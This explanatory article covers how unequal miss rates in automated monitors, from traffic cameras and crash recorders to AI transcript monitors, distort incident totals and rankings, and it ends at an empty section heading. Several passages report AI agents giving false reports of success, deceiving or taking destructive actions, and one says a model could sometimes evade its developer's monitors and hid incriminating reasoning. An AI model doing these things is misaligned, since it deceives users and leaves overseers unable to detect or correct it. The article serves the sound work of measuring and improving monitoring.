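# How uneven miss rates in automated monitors distort safety statistics, and how to correct them

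## What a monitor's count measures

An automated monitor is a system that examines events or records and marks some of them as incidents. Road authorities and AI developers now take many of their safety figures from such systems, because no staff could watch every junction or read every log. Monitors miss incidents, and they usually miss some kinds far more often than others. A published total therefore depends on both how often each kind of incident happened and how likely the monitor was to detect it. Epidemiologists have long faced the same problem with diseases that doctors see and report unevenly, and much of their work also applies to cameras and language models. Their methods use a few ratios and require knowing which incidents a count leaves out.

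### A camera and a transcript reader

*SMART Intersections* (Warchol, 2022) describes a monitor of the first sort. Researchers working for Pennsylvania's transport department filmed 15 road junctions for about a week each. Software tracked every road user and calculated the time between one leaving a spot and another arriving at it, where a gap of zero is a crash. Whenever a motor vehicle and a pedestrian or cyclist came within three seconds of each other, the software recorded a "critical event". Engineers then watched up to 100 of these events per junction and judged which were real conflicts, based on how close the two had come and whether anyone had swerved or braked.

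The other sort of monitor reads text. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line. Each session leaves a transcript of the messages, actions and results, along with the model's written reasoning where available. AI companies use agents for their own research, and they worry that a badly aligned agent could sabotage it. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, describes the usual arrangement in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*. A second model reads the transcripts afterwards and flags suspicious ones. Human reviewers examine those and decide whether the behaviour is worrying and how to respond.

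In both cases, the monitor flags a record when it classifies the record as containing an incident. The reference label is the engineer's or reviewer's careful judgement of a record, which analysts treat as true when they check the monitor. A category is a kind of incident that analysts count separately, such as collisions with pedestrians or an agent's false reports that a task succeeded.

### Verdict against truth

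Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 transcripts, and a person has also read them all carefully and knows which contain an incident. Each transcript falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it contains an incident and whether the monitor flagged it.

| | Incident | No incident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Unflagged | 30 | 958 | 988 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Each column gives two rates. In the column of true incidents, recall, which epidemiologists call sensitivity, is the share that the monitor flags, here 10 of 40, or 25 per cent. The miss rate is the share it fails to flag, 75 per cent. In the column of incident-free records, specificity is the share that the monitor leaves unflagged, here 958 of 960, or 99.8 per cent. The false alarm rate is the share it flags, 0.2 per cent.

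The top row gives precision, the share of flagged records that contain an incident, which is 10 of 12, or 83 per cent. The bottom row gives prevalence, the share of all records that contain an incident, which is 40 in 1,000, or 4 per cent. The monitor flagged 1.2 per cent of records, so the flagged share understates prevalence by a factor of more than three.

Overall accuracy does not show any of this. The monitor gave the right verdict on 968 of the 1,000 transcripts, but a monitor that never flagged anything would have been right on 960.

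Precision is the figure people most often have, because somebody has to review the flags anyway, and precision is the share that prove correct. But it contains no information about misses, since it is calculated only from flagged items. If the 30 in the table were 3, with the cell beside it adjusted to keep the row total the same, recall would rise to 77 per cent. If it were 300, recall would drop to about 3 per cent. Precision would stay at 83 per cent in both cases.

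In the Pennsylvania study, engineers confirmed on average only about 5 per cent of the critical events they watched, so flags had very low precision as signs of real conflicts. The review could not show whether the software had also missed many conflicts, because the engineers watched only flagged events. Precision also varied by location. The engineers confirmed 28 per cent of the events at one junction in Philadelphia. At another, in Allentown, they confirmed 6 of 64, where the study's rule of thumb of one conflict per 20 flags would have predicted about 3.

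Precision also changes with prevalence, even when the monitor stays the same. If recall and specificity are as in the table but only 4 transcripts in 1,000 contain an incident, the monitor flags 1 of the 4 and still raises about 2 false alarms, so precision falls from 83 per cent to roughly a third. Precision measured on a test set with many incidents will therefore overstate the monitor's precision on ordinary traffic, where incidents are rare.

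Developers publish recall for some monitors, but not for most. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the safety document that accompanied the model, describes a monitor that read the model's written reasoning for signs of deception. It estimates the monitor's precision at 81 per cent and its recall at 84 per cent on an internal set of conversations. As OpenAI pointed out, the monitor covers many kinds of deception, some minor and some serious. Its recall for a particular kind could be much lower than the pooled 84 per cent.

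In a hypothetical set of 100,000 agent transcripts, 200 contain a destructive action, such as deleting files the agent should not have touched, and 600 contain a false report of success. The monitor's recall is 90 per cent for destructive actions, which leave an obvious trace, and 25 per cent for false reports, which look like ordinary closing messages. It correctly flags 180 transcripts with destructive actions and 150 with false reports. Recall depends on both the monitor and the category, and when it differs between categories, the flag counts can rank them in the wrong order, as they do here.

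### Three ways for an incident to go uncounted

Besides strict misses, incidents stay out of the statistics most simply when nobody examines the activity in which they occur. Coverage is the share of all activity that the monitor examines, and it is often well below 100%. The Pennsylvania cameras ran for a week at each site. For *20 Road Safety Innovation Labs Deployed Coast to Coast*, a larger Canadian study of 20 junctions, Milligan, Babcock and Bogdon (2025) had three days of mostly daytime video from some sites and months of continuous data from others. To compare the sites, they kept only the hours from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m., so their daily averages leave out the night. Coverage can be much higher for AI agents, because transcripts already record their activity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company monitors all use of that model that involves tools, both internally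 and by outside customers, but this commitment does not extend to conversations without tool use.

In a true miss, the monitor examined the record but did not flag it. With cameras, the cause can be a simple measurement error. Kondyli, Schrock and Tousif (2023), in *Evaluation of Near-Miss Crashes Using a Video-Based Tool*, checked software from Transoft Solutions, which was also a partner in the Pennsylvania study. They measured about a tenth of the data from two Kansas junctions by hand and found that the software overestimated the time gaps between vehicles, with worse predictions in rain than in sunshine. Overestimating the gaps makes the monitor miss incidents. If a pedestrian and a car pass 2.8 seconds apart but the software measures 3.2, the event falls outside a three-second limit and is not flagged.

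Lastly, an incident the monitor flags can still go uncounted. A tired reviewer may dismiss a real case, or an automatic filter may discard the flag before any human sees it. GovAI observes that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports how often its monitors flag transcripts that staff have built to contain an attack, but not how many of those reach human review. Reviewers are supposed to dismiss false alarms, but a final count of confirmed incidents doesn't show how many dismissals were mistakes.

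The three losses compound because each one reduces what the previous one left, but they need different fixes. Better monitoring software, for example, can't catch attacks in output that isn't monitored. GovAI therefore asks developers to publish separate figures: the fraction of model output they monitor, the fraction of planted attacks that reach a reviewer, and the fraction of those that the reviewer escalates.

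### Counts and rates

Even a perfect count of incidents is hard to interpret alone. A rate divides the count by a denominator, the amount of activity in which an incident could have occurred. In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) considers what it would mean if reported AI harms doubled in a year. Systems might be failing more often, people might be reporting more diligently, detection might have improved, or twice as much AI might be in use. Santoro argues that nobody can tell these explanations apart without a denominator. That is right, but a denominator alone can rule out only the increase in use. If flags double while the number of sessions stays level, the rate also doubles, and the analyst still has to find out whether behaviour got worse or the monitor got better.

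Two of the Pennsylvania junctions show how much it matters what the count is divided by. In one week the software flagged 1,438 pedestrian events at a junction in State College, a university town, and 62 at the one in Allentown, a ratio of 23 to 1. But the State College junction averaged 1,499 pedestrians an hour and the Allentown one 63, so their event rates relative to pedestrian traffic were almost equal. Relative to motor traffic, which averaged about 5,150 vehicles an hour in State College and 3,620 in Allentown, the State College rate was about 16 times higher.

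Neither denominator is wrong. Someone deciding where to cross the road wants the figure per pedestrian, while an engineer with money for one new set of signals may reasonably go where the most close passes are. (The crash records point the other way again: from 2015 to 2019 Allentown had 10 pedestrian crashes and State College 4. A near-collision is a stand-in for a crash, and Warchol found that the junctions with more confirmed conflicts in the week of filming had not had more crashes in those five earlier years.)

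Categories can swap rank in the same way. The Canadian cameras recorded 397,731 near-misses between vehicles and pedestrians and only 17,066 between vehicles and cyclists. Milligan and colleagues also counted everyone who crossed, and found that about 1 in 770 pedestrians and 1 in 500 cyclists had a serious near-miss, defined as one with the vehicle travelling at 35 km/h or more. Cyclists therefore had the higher rate per person, provided the cameras detect both groups equally well.

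For cars, the usual denominator is miles driven, which works because someone records the miles. In other fields, there may be several possible denominators and no agreement on which to use. Santoro lists three for medical AI: every output the system produces, every clinical decision it informs, and every patient encounter in which it runs. A single hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs. If each stay triggers 300, then one harm per 1,000 stays is also one harm per 300,000 outputs, so a vendor and a patients' group could quote different figures and both be correct.

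For AI agents, the main choice of denominator is between sessions and opportunities to misbehave. The earlier example of 600 false reports of success in 100,000 transcripts gives a rate of 0.6 per cent per session. But an agent can only falsely report success when it has failed at something. If it failed in 4,000 of the sessions, it lied about 15 per cent of its failures. A more capable model that fails half as often and is equally dishonest about it would have a rate of 0.3 per cent per session, but still 15 per cent per failure. Customers who want to know how often a report will be false need the rate per session, while anyone asking whether the new model is more honest needs the rate per failure.

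Published figures differ by denominator in this way. The GPT-5 card reports that the monitor flagged deception in about 2.1 per cent of the model's responses in a sample representative of real use. It also reports a deception rate of 17 per cent on coding tasks that OpenAI had made impossible, for instance by withholding network access. The two figures come from different tests, so their ratio means little, but a large gap is to be expected because most everyday use does not involve such impossible tasks. OpenAI warns in the GPT-6 Astra card that error rates on its difficult test prompts do not represent average traffic. For the intermediate model GPT-5.5, OpenAI also estimated rates of disallowed content on a sample resembling ordinary use.

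The denominator of a flag rate has to include only what the monitor read. If a monitor reads 40,000 of 100,000 sessions and flags 80, the rate is 80 in 40,000. Dividing by the full 100,000 treats every unread session as clean.

### Who uses the figures

Developers and road engineers use monitors' counts to decide what to fix. OpenAI sorted its deception flags by type, compared GPT-5 with the earlier model o3, and found a fall in every type except failing to cite sources when instructed to. It described the monitoring as a way to identify and prioritise remedies. Road fixes are often cheap. In Pennsylvania, a sign forbidding right turns on red costs a few hundred dollars and a change to the signals costs $5,000 to $10,000, so the hard part is choosing which junction to fix.

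Regulators want to compare systems. Santoro notes that they can already do this for self-driving cars, because American rules require companies to report crashes and the mileage is available, so they can calculate each firm's crashes per million miles. Insurers have a similar need but less information. Several large carriers, including AIG, have asked regulators for approval to limit their exposure to claims involving AI.

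When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model had drawn roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, over more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks. Running both models through the same simulation makes the denominators comparable, but the monitor's recall, the share of misbehaviour it catches, may still differ between the models. The system card also reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI's other tests also suggest that Astra behaves better, so much of the fall may well be real, but we cannot tell from the flags alone how much of it is due to the monitor missing more.

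## How unequal miss rates distort totals, rankings and trends

A monitor that misses incidents gives totals that are too low. If it misses the same fraction of every category, the counts still show which kind of incident is most common, but if the fractions differ, comparisons between categories are wrong too. Simple arithmetic gives the size of the error, assuming for now that the monitor raises no false alarms and puts every incident in the right category.

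### Flags as a product

Let N_k be the true number of incidents in category k and r_k the monitor's recall for that category. Each incident has a chance r_k of drawing a flag, so the expected number of flags is

F_k = N_k × r_k

In the 100,000 transcripts, the monitor catches on average 200 × 0.90 = 180 destructive actions and 600 × 0.25 = 150 false reports of success. If it catches or misses each incident independently, the actual counts will typically differ from these averages by about 4 and 11, respectively.

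Suppose a different monitor caught 40 per cent of both categories. It would raise 80 flags for destructive actions and 240 for false reports. The total of 320 is far below the true 800, but destructive actions make up a quarter of both the flags and the incidents. Equal recall multiplies every count by the same number, which cancels out of any share or ratio. The flags would therefore show which category was bigger, and by what factor, even if the recall were unknown.

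The original monitor raises almost the same total, 330 flags, so the total gives no warning that anything is different. But destructive actions now make up 55 per cent of the flags. In general,

flagged share of k = true share of k × (r_k / R)

where R is the overall recall, total flags divided by total incidents. Here R is 330/800, or about 41 per cent. A category takes up too much of the count whenever the monitor catches it more often than average, and too little whenever it catches it less often.

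Unequal miss rates also distort road safety counts. Suppose 40 near-collisions at a junction involve pedestrians and 60 involve only cars, and a camera system detects 50 per cent of the pedestrian cases and 95 per cent of the car-only ones. It records 20 pedestrian cases and 57 car-only cases, so pedestrian cases make up 26 per cent of the count instead of 40 per cent. Car-only cases still rank first, but the ratio of car-only to pedestrian cases rises from 1.5 to nearly 3. A city that divided its safety budget in proportion to these counts would give pedestrians too small a share.

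Collecting more data does not correct this distortion. *Reflection on modern methods* (van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold, 2020) lists five myths about measurement error in epidemiology, the first being that a large number of observations makes up for it. A hundred times as many transcripts would give about 18,000 flags for destructive actions and 15,000 for false reports. Destructive actions would still make up 55 per cent of these flags, and with very little random scatter, this wrong figure would look more trustworthy.

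### When the order reverses

Suppose category B is truly commoner than category A. A will still come out ahead in the flags if N_A × r_A is greater than N_B × r_B, which rearranges to

r_A / r_B > N_B / N_A

The order reverses only if the monitor's advantage at catching A is greater than B's lead in true numbers. In the transcripts, false reports outnumber destructive actions by 3 to 1, but the monitor is 3.6 times as likely to catch a destructive action, so the order reverses by a modest margin. If the monitor's recall for false reports rose from 0.25 to 0.30, the two categories would tie at 180 flags each.

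Readers of a published table see the number of flags, not the true number of cases, so the condition is more useful to them when stated in terms of flags. If A has more flags than B, B is actually more common whenever r_A / r_B exceeds F_A / F_B. With 180 flags for A and 150 for B, that threshold is only 1.2, so recalls of 0.90 for A and 0.70 for B would be enough to put the wrong category on top. A narrow lead in flags is therefore little evidence of which category is more common unless someone has measured recall for both.

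Disease surveillance offers a real and much larger reversal. In 2008, laboratories in England and Wales reported 49,880 cases of *Campylobacter* infection, a common form of food poisoning, and 6,828 of norovirus, the winter vomiting bug. *Longitudinal study of infectious intestinal disease in the UK (IID2 study)*, by Tam, Rodrigues and colleagues, followed 6,836 people for up to a year to find out how much illness these reports missed. It asked them every week whether they had had diarrhoea or vomiting, and requested a stool sample from anyone who had. The table compares its results with the laboratory reports for four organisms.

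| Organism | Laboratory reports, England and Wales, 2008 | Community cases per reported case, UK | Community cases per 1,000 people per year, UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Campylobacter* | 49,880 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| Rotavirus | 13,935 | 43 | 13 |
| *Salmonella* | 9,885 | about 5 | under 1 |
| Norovirus | 6,828 | 288 | 47 |

Norovirus ranks last of the four in the reports but first in the community. The surveillance system picked up about one *Campylobacter* case in 9 and one norovirus case in 288, so it was 31 times as likely to detect a *Campylobacter* case. Norovirus was only about five times as common, so the condition for a reversal is easily met. Much of the difference in detection arises because people with *Campylobacter* were more likely to see their family doctor (about one in seven, against one in 23 with norovirus). The two 9.3s are a coincidence.

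Only 9 per cent of the people invited took part in the study, and Tam and colleagues had to estimate statistically which organism caused the 35 per cent of cases without usable samples. Neither problem seems likely to overturn a fivefold difference. The figures are old, though, and *The Third Study of Infectious Intestinal Disease (IID3 Study) in the Community* describes a plan to recalibrate the UK's surveillance data for each organism. The reversal alone does not mean that norovirus deserves more attention, since *Campylobacter* can cause lasting and occasionally fatal complications.

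### One recall figure for everything

An obvious repair is to measure the monitor's overall recall and divide the total number of flags by it. Overall recall is a weighted average:

R = (N_1 × r_1 + N_2 × r_2 + ...) / (N_1 + N_2 + ...)

The weights are the true numbers of incidents, so R depends on the mix of incidents as much as on the monitor. In the transcripts, R is 41 per cent because three quarters of the incidents belong to the category the monitor handles badly. If the developer tested the same monitor on a set with equal numbers of each category, it would measure a recall of 57.5 per cent. Dividing the 330 flags by that figure gives an estimate of 574 incidents, 28 per cent below the true 800. The pooled recall of 84 per cent that OpenAI published for its deception monitor also depends on which deceptions were in its internal test set.

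Even a pooled figure that is exactly right today becomes wrong when the mix changes. Suppose that next quarter the monitor is unchanged and the agents again produce 100,000 transcripts, with 100 destructive actions and 800 false reports.

| | True, first quarter | True, second quarter | Flags, first quarter | Flags, second quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions | 200 | 100 | 180 | 90 |
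| False reports | 600 | 800 | 150 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 900 | 330 | 290 |

Incidents rose by 12.5 per cent, but flags fell by 12 per cent. On average, each drop of one destructive action removed 0.9 of a flag, while each additional false report added only 0.25. Keeping the number of flags steady would have required 3.6 new false reports for each destructive action lost, but there were only two.

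Overall recall has dropped from 41 to 32 per cent. An analyst who divides the 290 flags by the old figure gets about 703 incidents, which is 22 per cent too low, and will report a fall from 800 in a quarter when incidents actually rose to 900. Dividing every quarter's flags by the same number can't correct the trend, because it leaves the direction and percentage change as they were. Dividing each category's flags by its own recall gives the correct counts of 100 (90/0.90) and 800 (200/0.25).

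The total was misleading, but the rows for the separate categories showed the correct trends. Destructive actions halved and false reports rose by a third in both the true counts and the flags, because the monitor's recall for each category stayed the same. A developer who publishes flags by category therefore lets readers see each category's trend even if nobody has measured recall, provided recall has not changed.

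This kind of shift in the mix is probably common, because developers fix the problems their monitors catch. A company that works through its flags will tend to eliminate the easily detected incidents first, and those that remain will be harder to detect on average. The number of flags will then fall faster than the number of incidents.

The British infection study shows that a pooled correction can be badly wrong for individual categories. Across all organisms, Tam and colleagues estimated 147 cases in the community for every case reported. Multiplying reported *Campylobacter* cases by 147 would overstate the true number about 16-fold, because that organism's own multiplier is 9.3. For norovirus, the same calculation would give only half the true number.

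*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* tests a subtler version of the problem, in which the analyst cannot see the categories at all.

For that 2023 paper, researchers trained a classifier to recognise favourable product reviews, using 5,000 reviews of books and electronics. Half the reviews were favourable, and two thirds of the favourable ones were about books. The researchers then drew test samples, varying only the number of favourable book reviews, so that the favourable share ranged from 25 to 75 per cent.

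The standard corrections assume that favourable reviews in a new sample resemble, as a group, those in the training set. When that was true, most of the corrections worked reasonably well. When the mix of books and electronics changed, they became less accurate, and the most sophisticated ones could increase the error instead of reducing it. The uncorrected counts became more accurate, but only by luck. They were normally too high in samples with few favourable reviews, but here those few were mostly about electronics, which the classifier missed more often, and the misses offset part of the excess.

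Sorting flags by category guards against this only if recall is fairly even within each category. For example, "false reports of success" might include blatant lies and subtle exaggerations. If the monitor catches mostly the lies, a shift towards exaggeration will distort the category's count just as it distorted the total.

### Differential and non-differential error

Epidemiologists have terms for unequal error, but they use them for a slightly different comparison. They usually study one disease in two groups, such as people exposed to a chemical and people not exposed. *Information bias*, a chapter of guidance from IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, defines misclassification of a disease as non-differential when the probability of error is the same in both groups. It is differential when doctors identify cases more accurately in one group than in the other.

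For a monitor, the groups might be two AI models, two junctions or two quarters. If there are no false alarms,

flagged ratio = true ratio × (r_1 / r_2)

where r_1 and r_2 are the recalls in the two groups. Equal recalls cancel. With recalls of 0.60 and 0.40, two equally safe models would appear to differ by half.

Studies could find more prostate cancer among firefighters, for example, than in the general population simply because firefighters have more medical screening. Many prostate cancers go undetected. A review of autopsies that IARC cites found incidental prostate cancer in 59 per cent of men over 79. The difference in screening was an important reason why the agency's experts judged that there was only limited evidence that firefighting causes prostate cancer.

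*Quantifying and Addressing Bias Associated With Imperfect Observation Processes in Epidemiological Studies* warns that anything that makes incidents easier to detect can be mistaken for a cause of them. If a transcript monitor caught more misbehaviour in sessions where the agent wrote out its reasoning, an analyst might conclude that writing out reasoning makes agents misbehave.

Language models that grade other models produce differential error too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company or family. A judge will mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same wrong answer. Suppose two models each make 100 mistakes, and the judge would make 40 of the same mistakes as the model from its own family but only 10 of the same mistakes as the unrelated model.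 It catches 60 of the related model's mistakes and 90 of the unrelated model's, so the related model appears to make a third fewer mistakes. The paper recommends calibrating error rates against true answers for each pair of model and judge.

Hiding the models' names from the judge wouldn't solve this, because the shared mistakes are in the answers. Van Smeden and colleagues make a similar point about blinding in medicine. People with a strong family history of a disease may remember that history more accurately, and they are also more likely to get the disease. The error is then differential, even if researchers record the history before anyone knows who will fall ill.

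They also warn that merging categories can change the structure of the error. In the two quarters of transcripts, recall within each category stayed the same, so the error was non-differential. But overall recall fell from 41 per cent to 32 per cent, so the error in the total was differential, even though the monitor had not changed. Any check that a monitor has the same error rates for two groups therefore has to compare them within each category.

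### Does equal error only weaken a comparison?

*Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* describes as a common misconception the idea that non-differential error always makes a difference between groups look smaller than it is. Statisticians call this effect bias towards the null, where the null means no difference. The misconception is reassuring because it implies that any difference a flawed monitor finds must be real and probably larger than it appears. EFSA's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*, written for European food safety assessments, states bias towards the null as a rule "with some exceptions".

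If a system's only errors are misses, and it misses the same share of cases in two groups, the ratio between their rates does not change. For example, if the true disease rates are 10 and 5 per cent and the system finds 90 per cent of cases in each group, the observed rates are 9 and 4.5 per cent, and the ratio is still 2. The gap in percentage points shrinks from 5 to 4.5, so whether the comparison weakens depends on which figure the analyst reports.

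False alarms change the result. *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies* works through the same two groups with the same recall, but with a specificity of 95 per cent. The system flags 450 real cases and 225 false ones in the first group, and 225 real cases and about 238 false ones in the second. The false alarms alone lower the ratio of flagged cases between the groups from 2 to 1.46.

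*Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* (Eusebi, Speybroeck and colleagues, 2023) found much the same in simulations. The simulated studies of 10,000 people compared the odds of a positive test in the vaccinated and the unvaccinated. With equal sensitivity and no false alarms, the estimated odds ratio was typically only 1 to 3 per cent too high. Unequal sensitivities of 97.5 and 92.5 per cent shifted it by up to 9 per cent in one direction or 4 per cent in the other, depending on which group had the better detection. With a specificity of 99 per cent, the typical error ranged from 8 to 38 per cent, always making the vaccine look less effective.

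A 1 per cent false alarm rate did more damage than a recall gap of five percentage points because so few vaccinated people were infected. In the scenarios with the most effective vaccine, about 2.4 per cent of them were, so false alarms added roughly 40 per cent to their true number of cases. Among the unvaccinated, 20 per cent of whom were infected, false alarms added only about 4 per cent. Serious AI incidents are usually even rarer than infections were among the vaccinated. *Exploring the potential of German claims data to identify incident lung cancer* describes a method for finding lung cancer in insurance records that deliberately puts specificity ahead of sensitivity for this reason. That makes sense for comparing groups, but every miss still lowers the total.

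The rule can also fail when there are more than two groups and some records are put in the wrong one. Dosemeci, Wacholder and Lubin (1990), in *Does nondifferential misclassification of exposure always bias a true effect*, showed that non-differential error can then exaggerate the risk in a middle group or reverse a trend. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agent sessions at each of three permission levels: read-only, limited and full. The true incident rates are 1, 1 and 5 per cent. Its logging software mislabels 400 full-permission sessions as limited, and these errors are unrelated to whether an incident occurred. The "limited" group now has 1,400 sessions and 30 incidents, a rate of 2.1 per cent. Limited permissions therefore appear about twice as risky as read-only access, although the true rates are the same.

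Even where the rule holds, it describes an average over many studies. Jurek, Greenland and colleagues (2005) stress in *Proper interpretation of non-differential misclassification effects* that a single result can fall on either side of the true value. This matters for monitors because incident counts are often small. Suppose one model has 20 incidents and another has 40, and the monitor catches a quarter of each on average, giving 5 and 10 expected flags. In more than two cases out of five, chance alone will push the flagged ratio above the true ratio of 2.

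Text classifiers already cause false findings of this sort in social science. In *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) examined 448,000 online comments that both people and Google's Perspective software had labelled for toxicity. The software was 92 per cent accurate, but it was more likely to wrongly label a comment toxic if the writer disclosed their race or ethnicity. A statistical model showed a small negative link between a comment's likes and its toxicity when it used the software's labels, but the link disappeared when it used the human labels. TeBlunthuis and colleagues also reviewed 48 studies that used such classifiers. Most reported precision or recall, but only one corrected its results for the errors.

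## Pedestrians, cyclists and cars: evidence from detectors and crash records

Researchers can measure a road camera's recall for different kinds of people fairly directly by labeling everyone in a set of street images by hand, running detection software on the same images, and counting the people it misses. Crash records are harder to check because nobody has a complete list of crashes. But every crash record begins with a trigger, such as an airbag firing or a driver calling the police, and some kinds of crash set them off much less often than others.

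### Age, light and posture

In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (2023), Li, Sarro and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 images from four collections of street scenes. Two annotators marked each pedestrian as an adult or a child, identifying 19,524 adults and 591 children. In a revised version published in 2025, the detectors missed an average of 24 per cent of adults and 44 per cent of children, and all eight missed children more often. This is probably because children take up fewer pixels, as the people the detectors missed tended to be small in the image.

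Darkness widened the gap between adults and children. The detectors missed 19 per cent of adults and 41 per cent of children by day, and 38 per cent of adults and 63 per cent of children by night. They were therefore 1.4 times as likely to find an adult as a child by day, and 1.7 times as likely by night. A street camera with these miss rates would record relatively fewer children in winter simply because more of them were walking home from school in the dark.

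A detector's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how badly it distorts the mix of people it records. The detector Cascade R-CNN missed only 5 per cent of adults, while another, CSP, missed 38 per cent. Yet the ratio of adult recall to child recall was about 1.3 for both.

The 2023 version of the paper reported that detectors missed dark-skinned people 7.5 percentage points more often than light-skinned people. The revised version, with the same number of labelled people, reports a gap of 0.4 points in the opposite direction, which is not statistically significant. All the skin-tone labels came from a single collection with 789 dark-skinned pedestrians. The earlier finding appeared in the paper's original title but should no longer be relied on.

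Miss rates also vary with posture. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors, including recent general-purpose ones, on 194,909 pedestrians filmed from cars in 31 European cities. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22 per cent of people on average. The miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people standing with their legs together than for people in mid-stride. For people in side view, it was 3 points higher than for those facing the car and 6.3 points higher than for those with their backs to it. It rose by about 21 points when a hip, knee or ankle was hidden, compared with 12 for a shoulder, elbow or wrist.

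Detectors do worst in some of the situations that matter most for counting near-collisions. A person crossing in front of a car is usually side-on to it, and a person stepping out from behind a parked car is visible only from the waist up.

The gaps also depend on the confidence threshold the operator sets. For one detector, YOLOv12-X, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.75 widened the gap between standing and walking people from 4.6 to 15.7 points. Operators who raise it to reduce false alarms may not notice that they have also changed which people are counted.

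All these rates are per image. A fixed camera captures many frames of each person crossing the road, and the system needs to detect them in only some of those frames, so it should miss fewer people than these rates suggest. It is hard to say how many fewer, because whatever hides someone in one frame, such as darkness or a van, will probably hide them in the next. Neither study tested detection of cyclists, so neither shows whether the Canadian cameras, which found a higher rate of serious near-misses among cyclists, detected cyclists and pedestrians equally well.

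### What sets off a crash recorder

Event data recorders, which store the last seconds before a crash, save their data when the car itself shows signs of a crash, usually a sudden change of speed or a firing airbag. They do not detect people. US rules set the speed trigger at a change of 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds.

Suppose a car weighing 1,800 kg and travelling at 40 km/h hits a stationary car of the same weight, and the two move on together. The first car loses half its speed, 20 km/h, and easily sets off the recorder. If it instead hits a pedestrian weighing 75 kg and carries them along, conservation of momentum gives a loss of only

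40 × 75 / (1,800 + 75) = 1.6 km/h

The car would have to be travelling at 200 km/h for the impact alone to reach the trigger. Emergency braking slows the car by about another 5 km/h in 150 milliseconds, but the total change in speed is still below 8 km/h. A collision that kills a pedestrian can therefore go unrecorded, even though a low-speed bump between two cars is recorded in full.

Counting only crashes in which an airbag fires also makes it look as if people outside cars are hardly ever involved. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, estimates that human drivers would have had about 1,020 crashes with an injury over the 271 million miles its cars had covered by June 2026. That includes 93 crashes with pedestrians, 65 with cyclists and 43 with motorcyclists, together about a fifth of the total. Waymo puts the number of crashes in which any vehicle's airbag fired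 at about 436. Collisions between vehicles, single-vehicle crashes and secondary crashes account for all but about 18 of those, which leaves at most about 4 per cent for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists combined.

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), ran into this problem when it investigated Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot. When it closed the investigation in April 2024, NHTSA reported that Tesla received data mostly from crashes that triggered an airbag, a seat-belt tightener or a bonnet that lifts to protect pedestrians. Airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of the crashes that police record. Tesla could also lose the data if the car had no mobile signal or the crash damaged its antenna. Tesla therefore did not know about every crash involving Autopilot, and NHTSA said this left the true crash rate uncertain.

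A regulator can avoid the problem by defining the trigger in terms of whom the car hits, as NHTSA's Standing General Order does. The order requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles if the automation was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), any collision with a vulnerable road user counts, as do airbag deployments, tow-aways, hospital treatment, deaths and certain property damage. But companies can report only the crashes they know about, and *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) lists unequal access to crash information among the limitations that NHTSA acknowledges. A taxi with cameras on every side will normally record a slight knock to a pedestrian, while a privately owned car may send its maker nothing. If so, the maker with better sensors will report more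 pedestrian collisions even if its cars hit pedestrians no more often.

Triggers can also inflate a category. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found 791 crashes reported under the order in which only the automated vehicle needed towing, against 159 in which the other vehicle did. This is surprising, because the other vehicle usually runs into the automated one, often while it is standing still. The difference arises because companies tow any automated car that cannot resume driving itself, however light the damage. When Jang treated every tow as a sign of a serious crash, reversing crashes made up about ten times as large a share of serious crashes for automated cars as for human drivers, but no reversing crashes remained when Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle.

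### From the road to the police file

Police records are the usual source for crashes involving human drivers, and they depend on someone calling the police. NHTSA estimates that police are not told about 60 per cent of crashes that only damage property and 32 per cent of crashes that injure someone. (Waymo's website gives the first figure as 60 per cent in one place and 69.7 per cent in another, probably a typo for 59.7.) One reason crashes go unreported, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), is that drivers in minor crashes want to keep their insurance premiums down.

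Police recall is therefore about 0.40 for damage-only crashes and 0.68 for injury crashes, so police files make the average crash look more harmful than it is. Neither estimate measures whether police hear about injured cyclists and pedestrians as often as injured drivers. Researchers can check this by matching police files with hospital records, and can also estimate how many injuries are missing from both.

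Recording also varies from place to place. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) calculated crash rates on city roads, excluding motorways. Human drivers had 4.63 police-reported crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 2.40 in San Francisco, but their injury crash rates were nearly equal, at 1.33 and 1.27. Part of the difference in the totals may come from the legal threshold for reporting damage, which is $300 in Arizona and $1,000 in California. But when Waymo (2025) removed comparisons based on police-reported crashes from its website, it noted that California's records systematically leave out damage-only crashes.

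The gap affects how safe the taxis look. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars had 76 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco. For injury crashes alone, the reductions were 81 and 76 per cent. These figures are rough because there were only 14 injury crashes across all the cities. Still, much of Waymo's apparently weaker performance in San Francisco probably comes from human drivers' crashes that are missing from the records.

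### Putting the missing human crashes back

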